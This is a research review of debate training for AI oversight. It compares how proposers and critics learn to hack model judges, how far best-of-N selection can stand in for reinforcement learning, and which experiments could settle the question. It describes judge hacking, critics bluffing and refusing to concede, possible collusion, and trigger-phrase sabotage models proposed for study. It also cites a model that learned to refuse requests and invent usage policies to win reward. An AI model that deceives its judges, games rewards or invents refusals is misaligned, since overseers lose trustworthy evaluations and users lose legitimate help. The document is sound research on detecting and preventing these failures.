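The mathematics team emphasised that judge hacking got worse, while Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind state in their title that debate reduces it. The two groups were mostly looking at different players. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a proposer trained alone learned to fool the judge so well that the proposer's accuracy fell, and adding a critic largely prevented this. In the mathematics team's runs, the proposer's accuracy kept rising even in consultancy, where it has no critic, so there was no decline for a critic to prevent, and the critic's own hacking stood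 out instead.

Kenton and colleagues saw the same hacking by critics whenever they did not limit the length of critiques. The mathematics team limited each speech to 768 tokens, which allows well over 500 words, several times the length of the longest critique at Google DeepMind. Its long debate also gave the critic two speeches. The critic spoke last in both groups' basic formats, so speaking last cannot by itself explain the difference.

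The judge probably mattered too. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge carefully checked Bob's objections step by step, but their weakened judge was easily swayed by bluffs, much like Llama 3.1 8B. No experiment has yet varied the judge and the word limit separately on the same task, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The difficulty of the task affects what each study can show. Kenton and colleagues note that Qwen3-30B-A3B had largely mastered MATH before debate training, both as a solver and as a judge, and they think this is why the mathematics team limited how much the model could write. Training under such a limit may partly recover an ability the model already had. The Google DeepMind study used harder problems, and the proposer had to learn to solve ones it had been getting wrong, which is closer to the purpose of debate. The Google DeepMind result is therefore stronger, although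 both studies used problems with a definite answer.

### What only training could reveal

Researchers who studied only untrained debaters would have missed most of this behaviour. In the mathematics team's experiment, the stronger judge looked nearly perfect at the start, and they would have recommended it. Training then produced a critic that persuaded this judge to reject correct solutions. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the critic often conceded early in training when it found no error. Later, under the same instructions to be honest, it almost never conceded.

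Training also spreads a successful trick from one question to others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, hacking developed faster. They found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards based on correct answers. They suggest that a phrase that fools the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect how a model answers all the others.

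In the experiment with the weakened judge, the judge who heard Alice's rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with one critique, but the two declined at a similar rate, and Alice ended up almost equally accurate with either judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at first. An inference-only study can measure a judge's initial performance but not its rate of decline, because the decline happens only while the debaters are learning.

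The value of a rebuttal may also depend on whether the debaters are trained. Rebuttals from untrained debaters made no difference to the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but in Google DeepMind's experiment with the weakened judge, the rebuttal produced a clear gain over the course of training. The two studies used different models, judges and tasks, so training may not be the only reason their results differ.

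## How well best-of-N selection stands in for training

Several inference-only studies used best-of-N sampling to estimate what debate training would do. Selection seems to be a reasonable guide to training that is short or changes the model only slightly, but it is a poor guide to long training runs, which can make behaviors common that the original model almost never shows.

### How far selection can move a model

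Suppose a judge could rank every speech a model might write, and let u be a speech's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If a researcher draws N speeches and keeps the best, a speech at position u becomes

N × u^(N−1)

times as likely as before. With N = 16, the best speech becomes 16 times as likely and the median speech about 2,000 times less likely. KL divergence measures the overall shift by averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected speeches, which gives

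KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical selected speech is therefore about six times as likely under best-of-16 selection as under the original model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, selection can at most produce the better one every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same text twice among its N samples, as with most debate speeches. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to several other measures of distance.

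Beirami and colleagues also showed that a best-of-N sample beats an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as judged by the same scorer that selected it. The table shows this limit alongside the chance that N samples include a tactic the model uses once in 10,000 speeches.

| N | Limit on KL (nats) | Limit on win rate | Chance of seeing the rare tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.04% |
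| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.10% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.16% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 98% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

Best-of-N selection can achieve a high win rate and still almost never find a rare tactic that fools the judge. Suppose a tactic works every time but appears in only one of every 10,000 sampled speeches. Best-of-16 selection would keep it whenever it appeared, but only about one batch in 625 would contain it, so a study of several hundred debates could easily miss it. A researcher would need about 7,000 samples per speech for half of the selected speeches to contain the tactic.

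Training can build on each success. If a model initially used a tactic once in 10,000 responses and every round of updates doubled the odds of the tactic, the model would use it more than half the time after 14 rounds. A model that always used it would have a KL divergence from the original model of at least log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is five times the limit for best-of-N selection with N = 16.

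A short training run can miss the tactic too. The 100-step run that the mathematics team priced contains 51,200 debates, in which a tactic this rare would turn up about five times. But training can reach the tactic gradually by first rewarding a milder, more common version, which makes the updated model more likely to try the full one.

### Imitating training without changing weights

The mathematics team distinguished three kinds of inference-only experiment by how much they can reveal about training:

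- Measuring the starting point. Researchers run debates with an existing model and calculate, for example, how closely the proposer's reward follows its accuracy. This indicates which way training will push at first.
- Reweighting samples. Researchers draw many debates and give more weight to those with high rewards, as best-of-N does. This can follow the effects of training further, but only for behaviour that the original model already shows reasonably often.
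- Imitating the learning. Researchers put earlier debates and their rewards into the prompt, or repeatedly rewrite the prompt to win more often. The model can then adapt, though not in the way that weight updates would make it adapt.

The team mostly measured how the debaters behaved before training, and found this useful for improving prompts. It also tried putting earlier results in the prompt so the debaters could learn from them. The debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, but the team thought their behaviour differed from what reinforcement learning would produce. The team did not try best-of-N.

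On paper, reweighting can imitate training of any strength. Developers often train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best possible result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the original probability of speech y and r(y) is its reward. If the rare tactic earns 1, everything else earns 0 and β is 0.1, the tactic's weight grows about 22,000 times and the model uses it 69% of the time. But researchers can only reweight speeches they have sampled, and a pool of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including the tactic.

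### Who picks the winning speech

Training reinforces the arguments that win the judge's verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. Best-of-N selection imitates this only if the samples are scored as the judge would score them.

| Study | What scores the samples | How the scorer handles the opponent | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | The judge | Placeholder argument | Up to 16 |
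| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to predict the judge | Placeholder argument | Mainly up to 16 |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | The debater model | Compares the debater's own samples with each other | 4 |
| Arcadia Alignment (2026) | The judge | Reads actual critiques and rebuttals | Up to 20, from a pool of 50 |

To test how much the scorer matters, Khan and colleagues kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but selected speeches with GPT-4-Base, a version without the later fine-tuning. Judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' strength. GPT-4-Turbo debaters also stopped getting more persuasive beyond N = 16, but the researchers had raised the sampling temperature for N = 32, which made the speeches more varied and may have made them worse.

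In 2024 Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose among the sampled arguments because they suspected it was the strongest judge available. This is sensible for finding good arguments but less so for imitating training against a weak judge, because a strong scorer may discard arguments that would fool a weaker one. For this reason, and because they drew few samples, their best-of-4 result is a weaker negative sign for training than they took it to be.

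The placeholder has a different drawback, because a speech that beats an empty argument may not withstand a real reply.

### A full tree of debates

Arcadia Alignment removed the placeholder by sampling every branch. Its 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language. The debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got each question right in roughly 5% to 60% of its attempts, which left room for improvement.

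Each question had a pool of 50 answers, with 50 critiques of each. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, replied "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was correct. Its score for the proposer was

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

With all the scores stored, the researchers could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without sampling again. If an answer ranks k-th from the bottom of the 50, best-of-n picks it with probability

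(k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n

They applied the same formula in reverse to the critiques, because the critic's goal is to lower the proposer's score. They worked out how well each answer did against the critic, then selected among the answers.

The invented scores below show how this can change the result. Each of Alice's two answers is paired with three of Bob's critiques, only one of which mentions that 1,001 is 7 × 143.

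| Alice's answer | Score with no critic | Scores after each critique | Average | After the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 is prime | 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 1,001 is not prime | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

With no critic, selection favours the wrong answer. The average critique is enough to reverse this, and the strongest makes the difference much larger.

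When Arcadia Alignment selected programming answers without a critic, the judge approved more answers while fewer of them were correct, a pattern called judge hacking. The same procedure raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking in programming and Lean. Rebuttals improved accuracy further in programming and the puzzles but lowered it in Lean.

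A debate contains more text than a single answer, so the researchers also gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better in programming and the puzzles, but in Lean the extra thinking helped more. The general pattern also held on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time.

### Why stronger critiques made no detectable difference

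Selecting the best of ten critiques had almost no effect on proposer accuracy in any of the three domains, so a static critic seemed to be enough. If this also held in training, developers could skip training the critic, and the 2018 proposal's emphasis on two debaters improving against each other would look misplaced.

The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. With best-of-10 selection from 50 answers, the top answer gets 18% of the weight, and the result is about as noisy as an average over ten answers. Selecting critiques adds noise, and only ten of the questions were programming problems. Programming debates with rebuttals showed a slight gain from stronger critiques, but when Arcadia Alignment resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, it could not tell whether the gain was real. It concluded that critic optimisation might be useful, unnecessary or harmful.

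The static critic was also stronger than its name suggests, because its score for each answer was an average over all 50 critiques, as in the fourth column of the example. A follow-up comment on the post separated the effect of averaging from that of choosing stronger critiques. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing stronger critiques made little difference except in programming debates with rebuttals. A training run that used one static critique per answer would get a much noisier reward, although the noise would partly cancel over many updates.

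The prompt also forbade the critic to concede. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic stopped conceding only through training, so Arcadia Alignment's critic started with part of what training would have taught it.

Stronger critiques did affect the results on individual questions. On five of the programming problems, selection favoured critics that had found an input on which the program failed. On another, no critic could find such an input, and selection made the proposer less accurate.

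One of the successes is less impressive than it looks, because the critique that succeeded contained an error. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. Alice's program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1). An ordinary critique failed to refute it and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique used the case N = 2 and M = 1, where the formula gives 6, and gave the right answer as 4. The judge's score fell to zero, although the correct answer is 5.

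The right answer is 5. Reaching the first end point takes one step and returning to the centre takes another. From there, a walker has an even chance of going to the unvisited end and otherwise wastes two steps, so the expected remaining number E satisfies

E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E)

which gives E = 3. The formula is wrong, as the critic said, but so was the critic's arithmetic. Selection had found a critique that convinced the judge, and it happened to point the right way.

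Arcadia Alignment had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics reasoned in text the judge could read. They often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge may no longer have given their claims much weight. Selection might matter more among critics that could reason privately first.

The judge's one-word verdicts seem to be a smaller problem. When the researchers let the judge reason about the programming problems and sampled it eight times per debate, accuracy without a critic rose, but their conclusions about optimising the critic stayed the same.

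Where debate helped in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a single untrained critique also gave most of the benefit. But in both studies the proposer could not learn the critic's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs with frozen critics suggested the opposite. A proposer in training can learn what a frozen critic overlooks and use it on every question, whereas selection can exploit only the oversights that turn up among a few answers. This would explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment itself suggested that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit a frozen one.

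### What selection predicted

| Effect | With selection | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters win more often | Yes | Yes |
| More persuasive debaters help a judge who cannot see the story | Yes for Khan and colleagues, though they also varied the model | Yes at New York University; no strong effect at Anthropic |
| More persuasive consultants help the judge | No; accuracy fell | No clear change at New York University |
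| A proposer with no critic hacks the judge | In some domains | Yes at Google DeepMind; accuracy kept rising for the mathematics team |
| Adding a critic makes the proposer more accurate | Usually | Yes in both mathematics experiments |
| A rebuttal helps further | In two of three domains | Yes with Google DeepMind's weakened judge, but not its normal one |
| A static critic is enough | Apparently | Apparently not |
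| The critic learns to overwhelm the judge | At most a slight sign | Yes, without tight word limits |

Best-of-N selection predicted the broad direction of these effects well. Using selection, Arcadia Alignment found that a critic could limit judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues later reported the same for training. Khan and colleagues' results with selected consultants also indicated that a model can become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

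Best-of-N selection was worse at reproducing the tactics that debaters learn in training. The selection studies did not report the impersonation that spread through Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, or the last-minute reversals that the mathematics team's critic learned. Choosing among samples can favour such a tactic on one question, but it cannot make the model more likely to use it on the next.

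These comparisons mix different models, judges and tasks, so some of the agreement may be luck. Radhakrishnan's run at Anthropic comes closest to a direct test, because it used both training and best-of-N selection on the same debater. Selection still raised the debater's Elo rating after fifty training steps, so the training had not exhausted the gains from selection. But Elo measures only who wins, and Radhakrishnan did not compare the tactics the two methods favoured.

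### The substitution argument

The case for using best-of-N in place of a training run depends on five premises.

1. Selection and training favour the same arguments. This is true when the judge scores the samples against real opposing speeches, as in Arcadia Alignment's tree. It is doubtful when another model does the scoring or the opponent is a placeholder.

2. When both methods reach the same judge score, the answers are equally good. The main evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. It used a second reward model, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence for the same improvement and for the same amount of damage from over-optimisation, but the relationship between the two scores was similar. Arcadia Alignment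 therefore expects the shape of its curves to carry over to training, though not where they end. That experiment had no opponent, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

3. Selection pushes as hard as training would. The 2024 forum dispute over best-of-N was mainly about this. Arcadia Alignment argues that its pressure was sufficient, because win rates moved by more than 20 points and judge hacking appeared by N = 10. Selection could probably also have matched the early training runs. New York University's trained debater beat its earlier self 82.5% of the time, close to the 83% limit for best-of-5. Anthropic's gain of about 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, just below the 67% limit for best-of-2. These are rough comparisons, because the limits apply to two responses to the same prompt and debaters argue opposite sides.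 Longer runs have no comparable limit.

4. Results on separate questions add up to what one model would learn from all of them. They do not if a trick learned on one question works on the rest, as Kenton and colleagues suggest happens with phrases that fool the judge. Best-of-N starts afresh each time, so it can underestimate the spread of both tricks and real skills.

5. An opponent chosen from a fixed pool behaves like one that learns. A larger pool gives a better choice of existing replies, but a learning opponent can develop new ones in response to what the other side has started doing.

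Best-of-N selection stands in fairly well for light training if the judge does the selecting. After light training, the model has changed little, it has had little time to start reusing a trick across questions, and its opponent is still much the same. A best-of-N experiment can then reveal a poor prompt, a judge that is already easy to fool, or a format in which wrong answers tend to win.

A failure under best-of-N selection with existing models does not rule out success after training, because training may teach debaters a skill that their samples lack, such as writing a rebuttal that helps the judge. Arcadia Alignment's claim that success under selection is necessary, though not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work is therefore too strong.

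Best-of-N selection is a poor substitute for heavy training. During training, a trick too rare to appear among 16 samples can earn a reward on one question, then spread to other questions and force the opponent to change too. In Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell. A selection experiment that matched only the early part of those runs would have shown the proposer improving but not the later decline.

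## Experiments that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would train the same model in four ways: with a judge alone, with a static critic, with a trained critic, and with known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues came closest to this in 2026, but they tried static critics only in preliminary runs and published no figures for them, so it is still unclear whether training the critic has any benefit over using a static one.

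### Four ways to train one proposer

All four arms should use the same starting model, training questions and frozen judge. The static critic is a frozen copy of the starting model that attacks each solution before the judge decides. The trained critic starts as the same copy, with the same prompt, word limit and private reasoning, but learns from the judge's verdicts. The proposer and critic should have separate weights in the main comparison. Otherwise, the proposer might improve just because the same weights were also trained to criticise.

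| Comparison | What it isolates | Result for debate training | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static critic against judge alone | The value of any criticism | The static critic helps | No difference |
| Trained critic against static critic | The value of adversarial training | Accuracy is higher, or lasts longer | No difference, or lower accuracy |
| Trained critic against known answers | The remaining cost of judge errors | A small gap | A gap as large as with the judge alone |

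The second row matters most because a benefit from a static critic would support using critics, but not the 2018 proposal that two debaters should improve by competing with each other.

In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, about half of each batch trained the critic, so a proposer with a static critic would get about twice as many updates for the same amount of training. Researchers should compare the arms once at equal numbers of proposer updates and once at equal total compute, including the critic's and judge's tokens. If training the critic improves results only in the first comparison, adversarial training works but isn't worth the extra compute.

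If the trained critic wins both, it may have won because it became more skilled or because it kept adapting to the proposer. A fifth arm can separate these explanations by freezing the finished critic and training a new proposer against it. If the new proposer is just as accurate, a developer could train a critic once and reuse it. If the new proposer finds the critic's blind spots and becomes less accurate, the critic has to keep learning.

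In *RLAC* (2025), which did not use debate, trained critics worked better than fixed ones. The critic names one likely fault in a biography or a program, and an external tool checks whether the fault is real. That critic gets no reward for a false objection, whereas a critic in debate can win with one if it convinces the judge. On programming questions, researchers could add an arm to the debate experiment in which a tool runs the critic's proposed test. If training the critic helps when the tool decides but not when the judge decides, the problem lies with the judge.

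Each arm also needs a best-of-N version. For each test question, the researchers would draw solutions from the starting model and select among them using the judge alone, the judge with ordinary critiques, the judge with selected critiques, or the answer key. They would then compare the selected solutions with those from training checkpoints that earn the same average reward. Arcadia Alignment plans a comparison of this kind. If selection ranks the methods in the same order as training, researchers can use it to screen designs with less compute. If a trained critic helps in training but not in selection, earlier null results from selection are weak evidence about training.

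The answer-key version gives only a loose upper bound on what training could achieve. A model that is right 20% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but training may not raise its accuracy anywhere near 97%.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be the proposer's accuracy when it answers new questions without a debate, measured at a stopping point chosen in advance. Kenton and colleagues compared peak accuracies, which they could locate only because they had the answers. Training should continue for perhaps three times as long as the judge-alone arm takes to reach its peak. The result would support debate training if the debate arm's accuracy held steady throughout, and would count against it if accuracy fell as far as in the judge-alone arm, but later.

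The researchers should record how often the judge accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. Both rates can change just because the proposer's remaining mistakes become subtler. To see what the critic has learned, they can have critics from different stages of training attack the same set of solutions. If the judge accepts fewer of the correct solutions when it hears from later critics, the critic is learning to mislead it.

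The critic's honesty needs a separate test. The researchers could plant an error in a correct solution and check whether the critic names it, and they could show the critic correct solutions and count how often it claims to find an error. The critic's private reasoning may help to distinguish mistakes from bluffs, such as when it concludes that a solution is right and then says it is wrong.

Finally, the researchers should ask the trained model to assess work outside a debate. If it invents faults more often than the starting model did, training has made it less honest, even if its answers have improved. If the critic is trained with separate weights, this result applies only to the critic, so the researchers should also test a version in which the roles share weights.

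### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose the true accuracies are 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, as in Google DeepMind's experiment. If each arm answers its own set of independent questions, the number needed per arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also uses a normal approximation for such calculations. Here,

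n = 7.84 × (0.199 + 0.189) / 0.021² ≈ 6,900

If a static critic captured half of the gain, distinguishing it from a trained critic would take about 27,000 questions per arm.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes two ways to reduce the number of questions needed. One is to sample several answers to each question. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, eight answers per question would reduce the variance by 58%, which would lower 6,900 questions to about 2,900. The other is to test every arm on the same questions and analyse the differences, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. With both methods, about 860 questions would be enough if the arms' average scores on each question had a correlation of 0.7, though the models would still write as many answers in total.

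These savings hold only if the analysis does not treat eight answers to one question, or several questions about one story, as independent observations. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions.

Adding more questions does not reduce the variation between training runs, and estimates of that variation differ widely. *What Broke & Why* reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs with different random seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, reports about half a point or less for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point for a smaller one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found a margin of ±2 points in estimated final performance across three runs, which is about as large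 as the whole effect of debate.

The table shows how many runs each arm would need for 80% power, even with unlimited test questions.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 2.1 points | To detect 1.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 4 |
| 1 point | 4 | 15 |
| 2 points | 15 | 57 |
| 5 points | 89 | 356 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic because researchers have to estimate the variation from the same runs, so a pilot with several seeds should come first. If the standard deviation is 1 point, four arms of 15 runs each would cost about $15,000, excluding the judge, at the mathematics team's estimate of $250 per run.

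The researchers should decide in advance the smallest gain worth having. A result that is not statistically significant would count against training the critic only if the whole confidence interval fell below that gain.

### Weaker judges, people and longer debates

An experiment with a single judge cannot show whether debate will keep working as models improve. The next experiment should repeat the main comparison with several judges, from one that can barely follow the solutions to one as capable as the starting model, and try several word limits for the critic with each. The results would support debate training if the trained critic kept its advantage as the judge became weaker, and count against it if weaker judges needed tighter word limits, because critics would then have less room to explain errors to the judges who most needed an explanation.

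Training directly on human verdicts would be expensive. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50, plus a possible bonus, to judge one debate about a detective mystery. At $4.50 each, the 51,200 debates in a 100-step run would cost about $230,000. It would be cheaper to train the debaters with a model judge and have people judge only debates from the beginning, middle and end of the run. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 65% would take about 1,470 independent verdicts at each stage.

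Rising human accuracy would be evidence for debate training, but if human accuracy fell while the model judge still seemed reliable, that would be evidence against using model judges in place of people. Liu and colleagues found that prepared rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, so debaters may be able to mislead people without learning anything very sophisticated.

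The test should also include a version in which people see only the disputed step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge may need to inspect very little of a transcript. If people judge the disputed step as accurately as the full debate, human supervision would take much less time.

Testing longer debates requires problems with long solutions, such as a large program with one hidden fault. Researchers could train debaters with one critique, with a rebuttal, and with several rounds that narrow the dispute, giving each arm the same total number of tokens. If the original idea is right, longer debates should produce more accurate proposers, and correcting the disputed step should change the verdict. If extra private thinking helps just as much, or the extra speeches mainly add emphasis, the result would count against longer debates.

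### A model that starts out deceptive

Kenton and colleagues told a model to deceive the judge, but left the study of deception learned through training to future work. To study it, researchers could first train a model to give subtly wrong answers whenever a question contains one of several trigger phrases, then use that model as the starting point in all four arms. Some of the phrases should be kept out of the debates and appear only in the final test.

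The result would be evidence for debate training if the sabotage also disappeared for the phrases where the judge could not catch it, and did so more completely than with the judge alone. If the sabotage disappeared only where the judge could catch it, the model would have learned from debate when it can deceive without being caught.

Two deceptive debaters might also cooperate. Kenton and colleagues say in their post about the 2026 experiment that debate training relies on models that do not start out misaligned enough to collude. Researchers could test this by teaching Alice to include a signal in her wrong answers and Bob to concede when he sees it, then train both through debate. Bob would earn more by objecting, but training can reinforce an objection only if he tries one. If Bob soon starts to object, competition has ended the collusion. If he keeps conceding while a separate, honest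 critic finds the errors, the reward for winning was not enough to end it.

### Questions that are scoreable but still difficult

The mathematics team asked readers of its research update to suggest datasets, because many that are easy to score have already been used to improve models. Debate training needs more from a dataset than ordinary training does:

- Researchers can score the answers, but the training process never sees the scores.
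- The proposer makes many mistakes but is capable of learning to make fewer.
- The critic can find some of those mistakes and could learn to find more.
- The judge makes mistakes too, but can follow a good objection.
- There are thousands of independent questions that the model has not seen before.
- The solutions are short enough to debate at reasonable cost.

These requirements conflict. Public questions are easy to obtain, but models may have seen them. Questions hard enough for the best models are scarce and often need long solutions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which Google DeepMind's problems resemble, produces 30 new questions a year, so it would take 230 years to produce 6,900. A dataset can also become too easy while researchers are still preparing the experiment.

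Kenton and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using a private dataset and a starting model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. This leaves the model room to improve, but the experiment may then measure how well training recovers abilities that other models already have. Another option is to write a program that generates new problems, such as code with planted faults, and computes their answers. This can produce many problems, but they may be too similar to count as independent.

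### Questions without an answer key

For tasks that nobody can easily check, such as judging whether a research plan is sound, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with one judge and using a more powerful model's judgments in place of correct answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give evidence that the more powerful model's judgments can be unreliable. They trained a small Llama model on rewards from a 4-billion-parameter judge and evaluated it with a much larger one. The Llama model learned to refuse requests, invent usage policies that the requests supposedly violated, and declare its refusals appropriate. The larger judge gave these answers high scores, and the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

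The small judge learned from the larger judge's scores and reasoning, so the two may share weaknesses. An unrelated evaluator might be harder to fool. Still, agreement from a stronger model isn't enough to show that debate training worked on a task whose answers can't be checked.

Researchers could instead use questions whose answers arrive later. For example, they could train a model to predict which of two experiments will give the better result, using a judge's verdict on its reasoning as the reward, then run both experiments and score the predictions. The results would support debate training if the model predicted better than one trained with the judge alone, and would count against it if the model's arguments became more convincing but its predictions did not improve. This test also needs many questions, because well-calibrated 70% forecasts are still wrong 30% of the time.

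A third possibility is to use facts that experts know but the judge does not. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their method could be useful, but the pairs cover only ten topics, so they are far from 100 independent questions. They also rely on public facts, many of which the stronger model judges already knew. Unpublished results would be better, as would research papers whose authors have since found an error in them. If debate training made a model better at identifying those errors than training with the judge alone did, that would show debate training working in a setting close to its intended use. If only the model's ratings from non-experts improved, that would count against debate training.

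### What a guarantee would require

Even a clear success in these experiments would not establish that a trained model is safe. Lechner and colleagues show what debaters would have to learn before their mistakes had a limit. They measure each debater by regret, which is the number of debates it loses beyond those it could not have avoided losing. A critic cannot avoid losing to a correct answer with an irrefutable argument, so that loss does not count. If the judge always applies its rule correctly,

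proposer's wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret

Suppose Alice gives an irrefutable argument in 900 of 1,000 debates and wins 940 in all. She lost the other 60, so her regret is 60. Bob lost 940, of which 900 were unavoidable, so his regret is 40. Alice gave at most 100 wrong answers.

Win rates alone do not provide such a limit. Lechner and colleagues construct a game in which the proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average, however many it plays, yet is wrong on average in at least a quarter of all the debates it plays. The critic never learns to make the objection that would win.

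Researchers could estimate Bob's regret by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob, which Buhl and colleagues propose as a test for exploration hacking. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob was probably not overlooking winning objections, and the result supports a guarantee. A large fall is evidence against a guarantee, whether Bob has found real errors or new ways to fool the judge, and researchers can use the answer key to tell which. Freezing Bob and continuing to train Alice would show whether Alice had stopped too early.

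Judge errors create a more serious problem. For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues prove an upper limit of 16kd mistakes on average, where k is the number of debates the judge gets wrong and d measures how hard the task is to learn from verdicts. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of debates, the limit is 1.6 times the number of debates, so it guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee needs either a much more reliable judge or a theory that better fits ordinary judge errors. Cooperation can also outperform competition in this theory, so researchers could add an arm that trains the critic, on questions with known answers, to lead the judge to the right verdict. If that critic then helped more on new questions than an adversarial one, the result would count against making the debaters compete.

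The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch also assumes that arguments are stable, as prover-estimator debate requires. Researchers could test this by slightly changing the probabilities of the subclaims in real arguments and counting how often the conclusion changes. The theory may cover useful work if the conclusion rarely changes, but if it changes often, the guarantee would not apply to many of the questions developers care about, even after perfect training.

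The required error rate depends on how the developer uses the model. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI researcher that works in an isolated data centre, where sabotage would take several bad actions. If it takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of bad ones is 1. At the 25% error rate of Google DeepMind's best debate-trained proposers, it would be 250. Most of those would probably be ordinary mistakes, but Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that each error could be as harmful as possible. They also require training to continue during deployment, so that the error rate does not rise as the work changes. An experiment could switch a trained model to a new kind of question and compare its error rate with and without further debate training. A low and stable error rate would be evidence for debate training, and a rise that the judge missed would be evidence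 against it.
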